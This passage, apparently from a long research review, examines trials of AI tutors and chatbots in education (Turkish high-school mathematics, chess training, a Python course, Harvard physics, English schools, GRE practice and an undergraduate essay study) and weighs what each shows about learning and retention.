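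GPT-4 in 2023 failed on about half of the practice problems, whereas the leading models of 2026 seldom get school mathematics wrong. A better model would remove whatever harm those errors did, but it would not stop students copying answers, and it would make their practice work look better. On the problems GPT-4 always solved, GPT Base students gained about as much in practice as GPT Tutor students, which suggests that much of GPT Tutor's lead in practice came from having correct solutions. With a current model, students using the plain chatbot might do as well in practice as those using the tutor and still do worse on the exam.

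Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions and withheld answers. A fourth group, whose chatbot had the solutions and gave them freely, would have shown which difference prevented the harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) therefore treats the result as suggestive evidence, not proof, that a tool's design can reduce the harm. In the simple comparison, the GPT Tutor group scored 2.8 points higher on the exam than the GPT Base group (interval 0.5 to 5.2). Laptops alone are unlikely to have caused the harm, since both groups had them.

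The protection also required teachers to write solutions and list common mistakes for all 57 problems. A current model could produce most of the solutions, but teachers may still know better where their own students go wrong.

### How far the result reaches

Students took the exam in the same session as the practice, and the researchers never tested them on the topic again. A later test could have given a different result, better or worse for the AI tools. In Rohrer and Taylor's experiment, the students who did better in practice were far behind a week later, so control students who had struggled with a textbook might eventually have overtaken the GPT Tutor students. GPT Base students, though, might have made up 5 points by revising at home. The trial shows that the tools created a false impression within 90 minutes, but not what students knew at the end of the year.

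Practice counted towards students' grades, which may have encouraged them to copy the chatbot's answers. Graded homework creates the same incentive, so the trial is more realistic in that respect, but students who choose to study with a chatbot for their own benefit may use it differently. Most of the students were also fairly privileged, as 77 percent had two parents with college degrees and 62 percent had private tutors. The researchers found little evidence that the effect on the exam depended on earlier grades, private tutoring or hours of study, though a trial of this size would miss modest differences.

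Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told the psychology news site PsyPost that the harm had surprised him (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). He also cautioned that the team tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". GPT Tutor mostly waited for students to ask for help. The researchers think a tutor that took more initiative might produce real gains, and some of them later tested different ways of timing help in a chess course.

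The published estimates have held up so far. Bastani and colleagues revised the paper's public listing in April 2026, and it still gives the same three percentages. But Donohue and Christensen reused the same data, and they point out that a true replication would need new students, ideally in a different setting.

Other studies from 2026 have tested parts of the result with different designs. Rismanchian and colleagues cite three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved performance in mathematics and reading but left people less persistent and less successful when they then worked alone. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that undergraduates who could use ordinary ChatGPT to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it did better on unaided tests. These undergraduates most often asked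 for explanations, while the Turkish students mostly asked for answers, which may explain much of the difference.

A study of about 27,000 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 tracked learning for longer than the Turkish trial did. According to *the 50 percent problem*, a commentary on the study, about 80 percent of the students started using generative AI between 2023 and 2025. About half of all students eventually had AI do all their homework, and the study found significant learning losses over time. Because students chose whether and how to use AI, the study is weaker evidence of causation than a randomized trial, but its results are consistent with students copying answers.

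FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* describes a randomized experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. Some students practised fractions with an AI tutor that explained their mistakes. Before moving on, they had to answer questions on the same skill correctly three times in a row, which was more proof of what they could do than GPT Tutor required. These students learned slightly more.

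## Chess clubs and a Python course: who decides when help comes

Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who helped run the Turkish trial, have since run trials in which software makes some of the decisions that students made there. With Stefanos Poulidis, they tested what happens when chess players can ask for the best move whenever they like. With Angel Chung and others, they built a Python tutor that picks each student's next problem.

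### A button that shows the best move

For the chess trial in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani recruited 216 chess club members who had trained for at least a year, about half of them 18 or younger, according to Glessmer's 2026 summary, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. The players practised at home on an app for twelve weeks, alongside their usual coaching. They were paid $10 and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

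The players practised against a chess engine set to their own level. At critical positions, the app told them there was a best move to find but not what it was. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found it or showed them the move they had missed and explained why it mattered. Everyone got these tips. A randomly chosen group also had a button they could press before moving to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation. The button was the only difference between the groups, according to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a page about the platform on Poulidis's website.

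After twelve weeks, the players without the button had improved by 64 percent and the players with it by 30 percent, Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. These are percentage improvements, so they can't be compared with effect sizes in SDs. In the training games, the players with the button did better at first. The others improved steadily and eventually caught up, even though the players with the button were asking for more help, up from about five requests per game in the first week to 11 in the twelfth. By the end they were asking for the answer every three to four moves, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online publication.

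The players judged fairly well how much they were learning, unlike the Turkish students with GPT Base, but they kept pressing the button anyway. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Another said, "I want to think for myself, not use the button." Many said that using it made training less rewarding, and the group with the button played 24 percent fewer training games. When asked what kind of training they would like in future, 40 percent of these players chose no tips at all, the most popular answer.

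The researchers tested the players again some weeks after training ended, and the difference between the groups persisted. Few studies of AI tutoring include a delayed test like this. Knowledge at Wharton doesn't give the size of the remaining gap, so it is hard to say how much the difference had shrunk.

### What the chess trial compared

Both groups in the trial got the automatic tips, so there was no randomly assigned group without AI. The trial shows the effect of adding the button, but it can't show whether either group learned more than it would have from ordinary practice. Both groups did improve more than a comparison set of players who had no access to the platform. But those players were not part of the random assignment, and people who sign up for twelve weeks of paid training are probably keener than people who don't. A 30 percent improvement may well be more than the players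 would have made without AI, or it may be roughly what a year-round club player would have gained anyway.

The button changed the kind of help players got as well as who decided when it came. It revealed the best move, whereas the automatic alert only indicated that there was one to find. Players without the button also saw full solutions, but only after trying a move themselves. To separate the effect of who chose the timing from the effect of the kind of help, the researchers would have needed a group that could ask for alerts at any time, or one that the app sometimes showed the best move without being asked. Without such a group, the harm could come from players choosing badly when to get help, from seeing the answer before making an attempt, or from both.

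Playing fewer games probably explains some of the gap. If improvement were proportional to games played, 24 percent fewer games would have cut the 64 percent gain to about 49 percent, which leaves more than half of the gap unexplained. Proportionality is only a rough guess, and since practice usually brings diminishing gains, the missing games would explain even less of the gap.

Poulidis and his colleagues attribute the rest to missed productive struggle. The losses were concentrated among requests for help in positions that were hard for the player but within reach, while requests in very easy or far too difficult positions made little difference. Bjork and Bjork's account of desirable difficulties would predict this pattern, but the players chose which positions to ask about, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. Skill gave no protection, as both strong and weak players came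 to rely on the help button. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial still had losses, but much smaller ones.

Chess has clear right answers, and the engine plays better than any human. Glessmer suspects that AI would do less harm where it offered something to think about instead of a correct move. On the other hand, the players were volunteers with at least a year of training, and many students given a chatbot for homework have less reason to resist it.

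The ease of asking also seems to matter in other tasks. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked a simulated AI assistant for help more often when asking was easier. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, although people who find puzzles hard probably ask for more help anyway.

### A tutor that picks the next problem

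In the Python trial, software controlled the order of the problems, but students could still ask for help when they wanted. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-month course for students at ten high schools in Taipei. The students watched recorded lectures and then solved practice problems on a website, with an AI tutor built on GPT-4o beside the code editor. The researchers instructed the tutor not to give direct answers. Students couldn't copy and paste, and they had to solve each problem before moving on. Those who finished the homework and passed the exam earned a government-endorsed certificate that they could use in college applications.

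Each of the ten modules had 40 problems at four levels of difficulty, and the homework usually required 15 of them. Half the students got the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

Most adaptive programs track whether a student's answers are right or wrong. That didn't work in the Python course, because students could resubmit their code until it worked, so everyone eventually got every problem right and hardly anyone did on the first try. Chung and colleagues counted serious attempts instead, using a language model that read successive versions of a student's code and ignored changes that only fixed typos or spacing.

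The algorithm used these counts to estimate three things about each student in each module: how many attempts she needed at the start, how few she would need after a lot of practice, and how fast she was moving from the first number to the second. A student who starts out needing four attempts at a standard problem and would eventually need one has a gap of three attempts to close. In the researchers' formula, every problem closes a share of the remaining gap, and harder problems close more of it. For a fairly slow learner, an easy problem closes about 21 percent and a very hard one about 57 percent.

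The algorithm started with many guesses about the student, based on earlier learners' records. After each problem, it gave more weight to the guesses that had predicted her number of attempts well. If she solved a hard problem in two attempts, for example, guesses that described a fast learner gained weight. It then simulated her next ten problems fifty times for each of the four levels, and gave her a problem at the level that kept her closest to a target set by the researchers. Under that target, she would do easy problems until she had closed 40 percent of the gap, medium ones until 60 percent, hard ones until 80 percent, and very hard ones after that. The slow learner above would therefore do three easy problems before her first medium one, and a very fast learner would do one.

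So the algorithm applied the researchers' own idea of good pacing to each student separately, rather than working out from exam results which order teaches best.

### A gain of 0.15 SD, and what produced it

At the end, students took a two-hour handwritten exam without devices. They had to predict what short programs would print and write two programs of their own. On a 100-point scale, students with the adaptive order scored about 3.6 points higher than the others, who averaged about 32. This gain of 0.15 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The 95 percent interval is about 0.02 to 0.28 SD.

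Chung and colleagues write that this equals six to nine months of schooling by some estimates. They get this figure by dividing 0.15 SD by the 0.20 to 0.30 SD that students in high-performing school systems gain in a year. That yearly rate comes from other subjects and tests, so it's of little use for judging gains in a first Python course.

The result also depends on which students are counted. The researchers randomized 1,047 students and analysed 770. Under rules they had registered in advance, they excluded 94 students who did not take the exam and 29 whom they had flagged for cheating. They also excluded 154 final-year students, whose course had started early and who had the algorithm running for only about half the time. With the final-year students included, the gain falls to between 0.11 and 0.12 SD and is no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Excluding them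 makes sense for testing whether the algorithm works when it is switched on, but the smaller figure is a better guide to what a school would get in practice, delays included.

Beginners gained about 0.22 SD, and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The difference is not quite significant, but it makes sense, because a fixed order is probably a worse fit for people who learn at very different speeds.

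The researchers attribute the gain to engagement. Students in the two groups solved about the same number of problems, but those with the adaptive order spent more time, made more attempts, and asked the tutor more questions about concepts and demanded answers less often. They also got harder problems on average, which take more time and attempts, so the difficulty could partly explain the extra engagement.

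Bailey (2026), in *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, repeats the researchers' conclusion that harder material did not drive the gains. The researchers' evidence is a regression on 28 students from an earlier pilot that assigned difficulty at random. Problems one level harder were associated with exam scores 0.42 SD higher (standard error 0.36), an estimate too imprecise to show that difficulty helps or to rule it out. Taken at face value, problems about a third of a level harder would produce the whole 0.15 SD gain. The pilot does give some reason to doubt that difficulty explains the gains, since harder problems seemed to help mainly students who already knew Python, while beginners gained most in the main trial.

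Every student had the same GPT-4o tutor, so the trial can't show whether the tutor itself helped students, harmed them or had no effect. The pilot gave some students human tutors instead, but it had only 52 students, who switched groups halfway through. There was no delayed test either. Chung and colleagues also randomized whether the tutor asked students to explain their reasoning, drilled them with quick feedback or acted as a fellow learner. The teaching style made no detectable difference to exam scores.

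The benefit of adapting the order of problems is less surprising than the Turkish result, but also less certain than one trial makes it look. Of the 31 earlier evaluations of adaptive learning software that Chung and colleagues list, 12 found no significant effect.

### Records of chess and Go

Both trials lasted months, but strong chess engines have been available to ordinary players for decades. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) uses more than five years of records from Lichess, a free chess website, covering 52,251 people and about 403,000 games against bots. After a game, a player can ask an engine to review each move and show better ones. Unlike the button in the trial, this help comes after the player has done the thinking.

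Players asked for this analysis after 21 percent of the games they won or drew and 11 percent of the games they lost, which suggests that many preferred to look at their successes. In a simple comparison, analysing losses was associated with better play later, and analysing wins with worse play. *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, an earlier version of the paper, presented this as a finding about what helps people learn. The effects were small. Each analysed loss was associated with a 0.05-point increase in move accuracy on a 100-point scale, so even ten of them would add less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

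In the current version, the effects of feedback on both losses and wins disappear after a correction for players' determination. Players who study their losses are probably more determined to improve, and determined players improve with or without an engine. Riedl and Bogert therefore looked for things that affect whether someone uses the analysis but don't otherwise affect how well they play. They used whether the player had ever tried the feature before, and how many games other people analysed that day, which drops when the site has technical problems.

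The correction has its own weakness, because keen players may discover the feature sooner. The estimate of zero effect is therefore less certain than one from a randomized trial, but the earlier claim that feedback on losses helps no longer has much support.

Records like these are better at showing what people do when no researcher directs them. Stronger players were more willing to study their losses and improved more from each analysis, so the gap between strong and weak players tended to widen. Players who used the analysis more also repeated their openings more often. They may have been memorising good moves instead of learning to find them, though playing fewer openings can also be a sensible way to specialise.

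Shin and colleagues (2023) found that human Go players made better moves after the arrival of programs as strong as AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professionals play their matches without a computer, so they made these moves unassisted. But Riedl and Bogert point out that Shin and colleagues could not observe which players were using AI or why. The Go study is good evidence that a profession can improve while strong AI is available, but it can't show how much an individual gains from consulting it.

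### A model of temptation

The chess players who wanted no tips seem to have thought that having the option could make them worse off. Standard economic theory says it can't, because a person can ignore an extra option. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) give a mathematical account of how the players could be right. Their example is a junior researcher deciding whether to hand work to an AI agent, but the reasoning applies to anyone learning a skill.

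In each period the researcher picks a short project, which yields 1 immediately if it succeeds, or a long one, which yields more but only in the next period. A skilled researcher always succeeds, while an unskilled one succeeds more often with AI than without it. Working alone gives an unskilled researcher a chance to become skilled by the next period, but using AI leaves her skill unchanged.

Suppose the long project is worth 4 in today's terms, and an unskilled researcher succeeds half the time alone and 80 percent of the time with AI. With AI, she earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 in every period. Alone, she earns 2 in the first period, then becomes skilled and earns 4 in every later period. Learning is the better choice if later periods carry more than 60 percent of the weight in her decision. If she is less patient, she does the long project with AI and never learns, which Fudenberg and Levine call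 "blowing off". So far she has no self-control problem, and by her own standards she is better off with AI.

They then add a penalty for resisting temptation. Whenever she picks an option with a lower immediate payoff than the best one available, she loses α × (the difference)², where α measures how hard she finds it to resist. The long project has no immediate payoff. Without AI, the best immediate payoff she could expect is 0.5, so the penalty for choosing the long project is 0.25α. With AI it is 0.8, which raises the penalty to 0.64α and makes the long project harder to choose, even if she never uses the AI.

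The availability of AI can therefore lead her to drop the long project and do the short one with AI, which Fudenberg and Levine call "discouragement". It can also lead her to do the short project without AI, which they call "reversal". Reversal happens only because the cost grows faster than the temptation. If the cost were proportional to the temptation, AI would raise the cost of every option that doesn't use it by the same amount, and their order would not change.

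AI can also increase learning in this model. Being skilled makes the long project harder to stick to, because a skilled researcher could always earn a guaranteed 1 today. With the numbers above and α at 3.6, which represents a severe self-control problem, a researcher without AI can stay unskilled and earn 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 per period from the long project. If she becomes skilled, the long project is worth only 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 to her, so she takes the short one and earns 1. She therefore prefers to stay unskilled.

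AI makes staying unskilled less attractive. If she stays unskilled, her best option is now the long project with AI, which is worth only 3.2 − 2.3 = 0.9 because the temptation of quick AI-assisted results is so strong. Becoming skilled and earning 1 is now the better choice, provided she is patient enough to accept a poor first period. In this model, she learns more because of AI but is worse off, ending up with 1 instead of 1.1.

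Fudenberg and Levine assume that working alone teaches more than working with AI, so their model can't be evidence that it does. They also treat all AI as one thing, and say the model can't capture the difference between an ordinary chatbot and a well-designed tutor. The model does help explain why the chess players' awareness didn't protect them. If resisting the button takes effort on every move, a player can know how using it affects her and still press it. In that case, removing the button or making it slower to use would help more than warning her about it, although the chess trial didn't test delays or limits on requests.

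## Tutors tested straight after the lesson: Harvard physics, English schools and GRE practice

The Python trial could not show how an AI tutor compares with a human teacher. Three other trials compared the two in a Harvard physics course, in English secondary schools, and in practice for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. On average, students did about as well with an AI tutor as with human teaching, or better. But all three measured learning straight after the help ended.

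### A physics tutor in place of a class

Physical Sciences 2 is Harvard's introductory physics course for life-science students. Gregory Kestin, who teaches it, built an AI tutor called PS2 Pal in summer 2023. That autumn he led a study comparing the tutor with the course's ordinary classes, published as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers randomly split 194 students into two groups. In the first week, one group studied surface tension at home with the tutor while the other went to class. The next week the groups swapped for a lesson on fluid flow. In this crossover design, every student learns both ways, so a stronger group does not favour either method. The students took a short test before and after each lesson.

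The class was a strong comparison for the tutor. Kestin's students first work on problems in groups while he gives feedback, and he explains the material after some trial and error instead of lecturing in the traditional way. He tried to reproduce this with the tutor. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, students at home did the same activities, and Kestin gave the model the correct solutions and the feedback notes he had planned to use in class.

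Liang's *AI tutoring outperforms active learning* reproduces the instructions given to the model. It had to assume that the student was new to the topic, keep its replies to a few sentences, give away only one step at a time, and encourage an attempt if a student asked for the answer in the first message. It could confirm a right answer and reveal the answer to a student who demanded it, whereas GPT Tutor in the Turkish trial was instructed never to give the full solution.

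The median score on a six-point scale rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class. An economist's blog post, *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025), gives the effect as 0.63 SD after adjusting for the pre-test, the midterm exam and earlier proficiency in physics. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 74th. The effect is more than twice the average for human tutoring in the trials that Nickow and colleagues pooled, but the comparison favours the AI tutor because the Harvard test covered a single lesson that had just ended. Narrow tests given soon after teaching tend to show large effects, as in Bloom's experiments.

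Students also reported more engagement and motivation with the tutor when they rated their agreement with statements such as "I felt motivated when working on a difficult question." Their test scores were higher with the tutor too, unlike those of the Turkish students who used GPT Tutor.

The claim that students learned more in less time is weaker. Students spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 for the class, but the 60 minutes is the assumed length of the lesson and includes any time students spent waiting or chatting. Liang, who works on an AI tutoring product, found in the raw data that times with the tutor ranged from 32 seconds to 211 minutes.

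Supervisors watched the home sessions over Zoom, which made it harder, but not impossible, for students to consult a chatbot during the final test. Because the sessions were scheduled, the trial could not show how many students would use the tutor on their own initiative.

### Double the gain, or a score one-fifth higher

Kestin and colleagues reported that the median gain with the tutor was more than double the gain in class. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning: a re-analysis*, Clay Ford (2026) reproduced that result from their public data, then tried other methods. The table gives his main results. The predicted scores are calculated from his models for a student who scored 2.75 on the pre-test.

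| What the method compares | Class | AI tutor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median final score, minus the median pre-test score of all students | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.3 |
| Median of each student's own gain | 1.21 | 1.58 | 1.3 |
| Predicted final score | 3.60 | 4.28 | 1.19 |
| Predicted final score, only students with records for both lessons | 3.72 | 4.33 | 1.16 |

Ford concludes that the tutor helped but did not double the effect. However, his last two ratios contradict the original claim less than they seem to, because they compare final scores, which include what students already knew, while the first two compare gains. Subtracting the starting 2.75 points from the predicted scores in the third row gives gains of 0.85 and 1.53 points, a ratio of 1.8. For students with both records, the ratio is 1.6.

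The advantage in points depends less on the method. Ford's models put it at 0.6 to 0.7 points out of six, and the 95 percent interval for one of them runs from 0.48 to 0.95. These models are probably more trustworthy than simply subtracting each student's pre-test score from the final score. One extra point on the pre-test went with less than 0.2 extra points on the final test, so subtracting the whole pre-test score adds a good deal of noise.

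The data also have gaps, since only 122 students (63 percent) have records for both lessons. Another 52 have a record only for the class and 20 only for the tutor, so more than a quarter are missing from the tutor's results. If weaker students were more likely to be missing, the tutor's average would be too high. Ford's last comparison leaves out everyone with a single record, and the tutor's advantage falls only from 0.69 points to 0.61, so the missing students do not explain most of it.

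### Why the physics tutor may have worked

Kestin and his colleagues credit the tutor's design. It made students do the work, gave them one short step at a time to avoid overloading them, drew on correct solutions instead of the model's own physics, and gave each student personal feedback and control of the pace. Kelly Miller, who led the study with Kestin, told the Harvard Gazette that well-prepared students are sometimes bored in class while others struggle to keep up (*Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled*, 2024).

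The trial tested all these features together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Active work and correct answers can't easily explain an advantage over the class, because its students also worked actively on the same problems and their teacher also knew the answers. Pace, personal feedback and the quiet of working alone are likelier reasons. The features shared with the class may make PS2 Pal better than an ordinary chatbot, but no group in the trial used one.

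GPT Tutor also had correct solutions and gave one hint at a time, yet the Turkish students who used it learned no more than students with a textbook. It helped students practise topics that a teacher had just reviewed, whereas PS2 Pal taught topics that were mostly new to its students. Kestin thinks current AI is better suited to introducing topics, because that requires little knowledge of the individual student. He told KQED that PS2 Pal also seemed to help with basic homework problems but not with advanced ones.

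Harvard undergraduates are also unusually well prepared. The trial is good evidence that a carefully built tutor can introduce a topic to such students at least as well as a good class can, but it is much weaker evidence of how well one would teach a 14-year-old who is behind in mathematics.

### Teachers who approved every message

In May and June 2025, Google and the British company Eedi ran a trial of their own products with students of about that age. The products were LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained further for teaching, and Eedi's mathematics website, which schools use in lessons. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports results for 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five English secondary schools.

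Eedi's lessons consist of short units of multiple-choice questions, and each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. For example, a student who thinks that 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5 has probably added the numerators and the denominators separately. Students who got the first question of a unit wrong received one of three kinds of help. The 91 students in the control group read a prewritten hint about their mistake. The other 74 had typed conversations, each randomly assigned to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The students could not tell which kind of tutor they had.

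LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception. It was told to ask questions that would help the student find the mistake, without revealing the answer. A tutor read every message before the student did and could approve, edit or replace it. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, approved 74.4 percent of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. A later review found five factual errors and no harmful content.

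The student then retried the question and, if necessary, tried a new one on the same topic. The researchers measured transfer by success on the next unit's first question, since each unit covered a different topic that built on the one before. The table gives success rates, with 95 percent credible intervals in brackets. Under the researchers' model, each interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true rate.

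| Help after the mistake | Same question again | Any later question in the unit | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4 (63.8–66.9) | 86.8 (85.7–88.0) | 56.2 (54.2–58.2) |
| Human tutor | 91.2 (88.5–93.6) | 94.9 (92.6–96.8) | 60.7 (55.8–65.4) |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0 (90.4–95.3) | 95.4 (93.1–97.1) | 66.2 (61.1–71.2) |

The first two columns are weak evidence of learning, because a student who has just discussed a question usually gets it right on the second try. More than 90 percent of students in each tutored group did so, which left little room for a difference between them. By the next unit, the advantage of human tutoring over a written hint had shrunk from 26 points to 4.5.

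LearnLM's advantage over human tutors on the next unit was 5.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6 percent probability that LearnLM was better, which is encouraging, but the difference would not be statistically significant on a conventional test.

The researchers put the probability that LearnLM beat the written hints above 99.9 percent, which may be overconfident. An interval as narrow as the one reported for hints would require roughly 2,400 independent answers, or about 26 from each student in the control group. Answers from the same student tend to be alike, and the methods section describes an adjustment for earlier performance but none for repeated answers. If the statistical model treated the answers as independent, the true uncertainty is larger than reported. This matters less for the comparison with human tutors, because the same students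 had both kinds of conversation.

The trial also tested LearnLM working with a teacher. The tutors' most common reason for editing a draft was to change the pace (44 percent of edits), often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had understood and wanted to move on. Without a supervisor, those students might have disengaged.

According to Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, Bibi Groot, a behavioural scientist at Eedi, thinks LearnLM did better because it made students find their misconceptions themselves, while the human tutors tended to spot and fix them quickly. This explanation is plausible and fits the idea of productive struggle, but the trial did not test it directly. Some tutors said they had picked up ideas from LearnLM's drafts. If they used those ideas when working alone, the trial would understate the difference. Groot calls the trial a small first study and says it is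 not definitive proof.

### An hour of GRE practice

No human checked the AI tutor's messages in *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a much larger trial. Handshake AI, part of a company that runs a job site for students, funded it and recruited the participants. The analysis covered 2,469 sessions with 2,383 people. Participants took a 27-question test in either mathematics or verbal reasoning and spent five minutes reviewing their mistakes. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching videos unrelated to the exam. Immediately afterwards, they took a second test with new questions on the same concepts.

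The AI tutors were 13 general models from several developers, with two light prompts. One prompt was for planning a lesson and writing practice problems, and the other was for tutoring. The models received the participant's mistakes on the first test but never received the second test.

Students with an AI tutor gained 6.15 percentage points more than the control group (95 percent interval 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. Their gain was 0.58 points smaller than that of students with human tutors (90 percent interval for AI minus human, −2.18 to +1.03).

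A small trial can miss a large difference between two methods, so failing to find one does not show that they are equal. Before the comparison, Northcutt and colleagues therefore set a margin of 0.25 SD of the learning gains, which came to 4.09 points. They called AI and human tutoring equivalent if the whole 90 percent interval for the difference lay inside that margin. The interval lay inside it for both subjects combined and for mathematics, but not for verbal reasoning, where human tutors had the highest average.

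The 4.09-point margin is generous, because it is about two-thirds of the AI tutors' gain over the control group. The combined interval is much narrower than the margin, and it suggests that AI tutoring gave at least about two-thirds of the benefit of human tutoring. Results for single models are less certain. Gemma 4 31B, a small open model from Google, cost about 7 cents a session, against a reference price of $75 an hour for a human tutor, but it passed the test only narrowly (p = 0.044). Six models passed, and the researchers did not correct for testing so many.

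The larger gap in the design is that no group practised without the tutor. The control group watched unrelated videos, so the trial can't separate the effect of the tutor's teaching from that of spending an hour on GRE problems. In the mathematics sessions, students who got more practice problems right also gained more, and faster replies from the tutor were associated with more messages and more correct answers. These correlations fit the idea that active work matters, but they don't show that it caused the gains, and they did not appear in the verbal sessions.

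The result raises a question about Kestin's view that careful prompting and correct solutions are essential. The models in *StudentBench* were given neither, and some that expert tutors rated poorly at planning lessons and writing problems still produced gains similar to those from human tutors. Newer models' greater accuracy may be part of the reason. But students disputed about 11 percent of the mathematics answers from GPT-5.4 mini, the most disputed model, though a disputed answer was not necessarily wrong.

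Human tutors did better than an AI tutor in an experiment that Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan ran at one English college for 16- to 18-year-olds. Downes (2026) discusses it in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*. According to a Xinhua report on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026), students worked on hard mathematics problems for two 20-minute rounds with a human tutor, an AI tutor from Khan Academy, or a web search with AI features turned off. The human-tutored group solved the most problems, and 5.8 percent of them reported feeling stressed afterwards, against 19.2 percent of the AI-tutored group and 32 percent of those who searched. The students had help while they solved the problems, so the experiment measured assisted performance, and its result does not contradict *StudentBench*.

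### What a test straight after the lesson can show

Even straight after the lesson, a test taken without the tutor can rule out the simplest kind of false competence, where students do well only while the tutor is helping. The Harvard students kept a clear advantage without the tutor, unlike the Turkish students who used GPT Tutor. The physics and GRE results are therefore better evidence of learning than scores earned with a tutor's help.

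An immediate test can't show how much students will remember a month later. In Bjork and Bjork's terms, it measures retrieval strength more than storage strength. Two groups can forget at different rates. In Ford's model, the gains were 1.53 points with the physics tutor and 0.85 in class. If the class kept 80 percent of its gain, the tutored students would lose their lead only if they forgot more than half of theirs. That is a big difference, but Rohrer and Taylor's experiment shows that a lead during practice can vanish within a week. The lead could also grow if students who had worked at their own pace understood the material better.

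How much this matters depends on what the tutor is for. Kestin wants students to meet a new topic with PS2 Pal before class, so that class time can go to harder problems, and he does not want it to replace classes. A test straight after the session is close to the right measure of whether students are ready for class the next day. It is the wrong measure for a tutor meant to replace a teacher or prepare someone for an exam months later.

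Short trials can miss benefits as well as exaggerate them. Eedi describes an independently evaluated trial of its website, without an AI tutor, among 3,448 students in 20 schools. After six months there was no clear difference from the control schools. The effect was 0.17 SD after a year and about 0.3 SD after two. A second trial found a smaller effect that was not significant. Eedi attributes the smaller effect to teachers who set the homework but did not use the results in class.

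Northcutt and colleagues did not test retention, partly because the models would be out of date by the time a long study came out. Eedi and Google began a second trial, with a stronger design, in spring 2026. In the registered plan, each student stays in one of four groups for a whole term and takes a standardized mathematics test at the start and end (Brazão, 2026, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*). The trial has 1,525 students, according to Eedi's *Launched*. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but does not appear to have published them yet. Google has also run an eight-week trial of a different tool, Gemini's Guided Learning, which Ghahramani (2026) describes in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*.

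Kestin, at Harvard, said in October 2025 that research on retention was in progress (Harvard Gazette, *What if AI could help students learn*, 2025). The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* describes three school trials in England planned for 2027. Two of them will test students one to three weeks after they study.

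## Studying with a chatbot, then being tested without it

Few students study with anything as carefully built as PS2 Pal or LearnLM. Four groups of researchers gave people AI tools that could do the work for them, then tested those people without the tools, from moments to 45 days later. Two groups found that people had learned more with AI, and two found that they did worse.

### A new topic in 35 minutes

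In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes gave each of 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States a topic that most knew little about: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. The students had up to 35 minutes to read a short text, learn more about the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Roughly half could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab. The rest could search the web but not use AI, and two proctors watched each room. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay on the same topic, again without help. The researchers had not told them to expect more tests, and none reported studying in between.

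Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the assignment, so the experiment shows how much students learn in a given time. It does not show how they would use any time that AI saved them.

On the first test, students without AI got 56.3 percent of the answers right, and those offered AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). A week later the advantage had shrunk by nearly half, to 3.9 points (0.21 SD), with a 95 percent interval from about −0.2 to 8 points, which just includes zero. The drop looks smaller in SDs because the second test had ten questions instead of five, so scores varied less and each point equaled more SDs.

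These are intention-to-treat effects, and only about two-thirds of the students offered ChatGPT used it. Students in the AI group were also about 10 percentage points more likely to admit later that they had broken the rules by looking things up during the first test. Excluding those who admitted it cuts the gain on that test from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, so its result is better evidence of learning, though it is less precise.

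The essay results were similar. Graders rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 SD higher, but a detector flagged far more of their text as AI-written, so those ratings partly reflect the chatbot's work. The second essays contained almost no AI text, and the AI group's were still rated 0.24 SD higher, though this difference also fell just short of significance.

The AI group did not think they knew more than the other students. The researchers asked students how much AI had changed their score on the second test, or would have changed it. Students who had gone without AI guessed 25.5 points. Students who had been free to use it guessed 3 points, close to the actual 3.9.

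### Asking for explanations and asking for an essay

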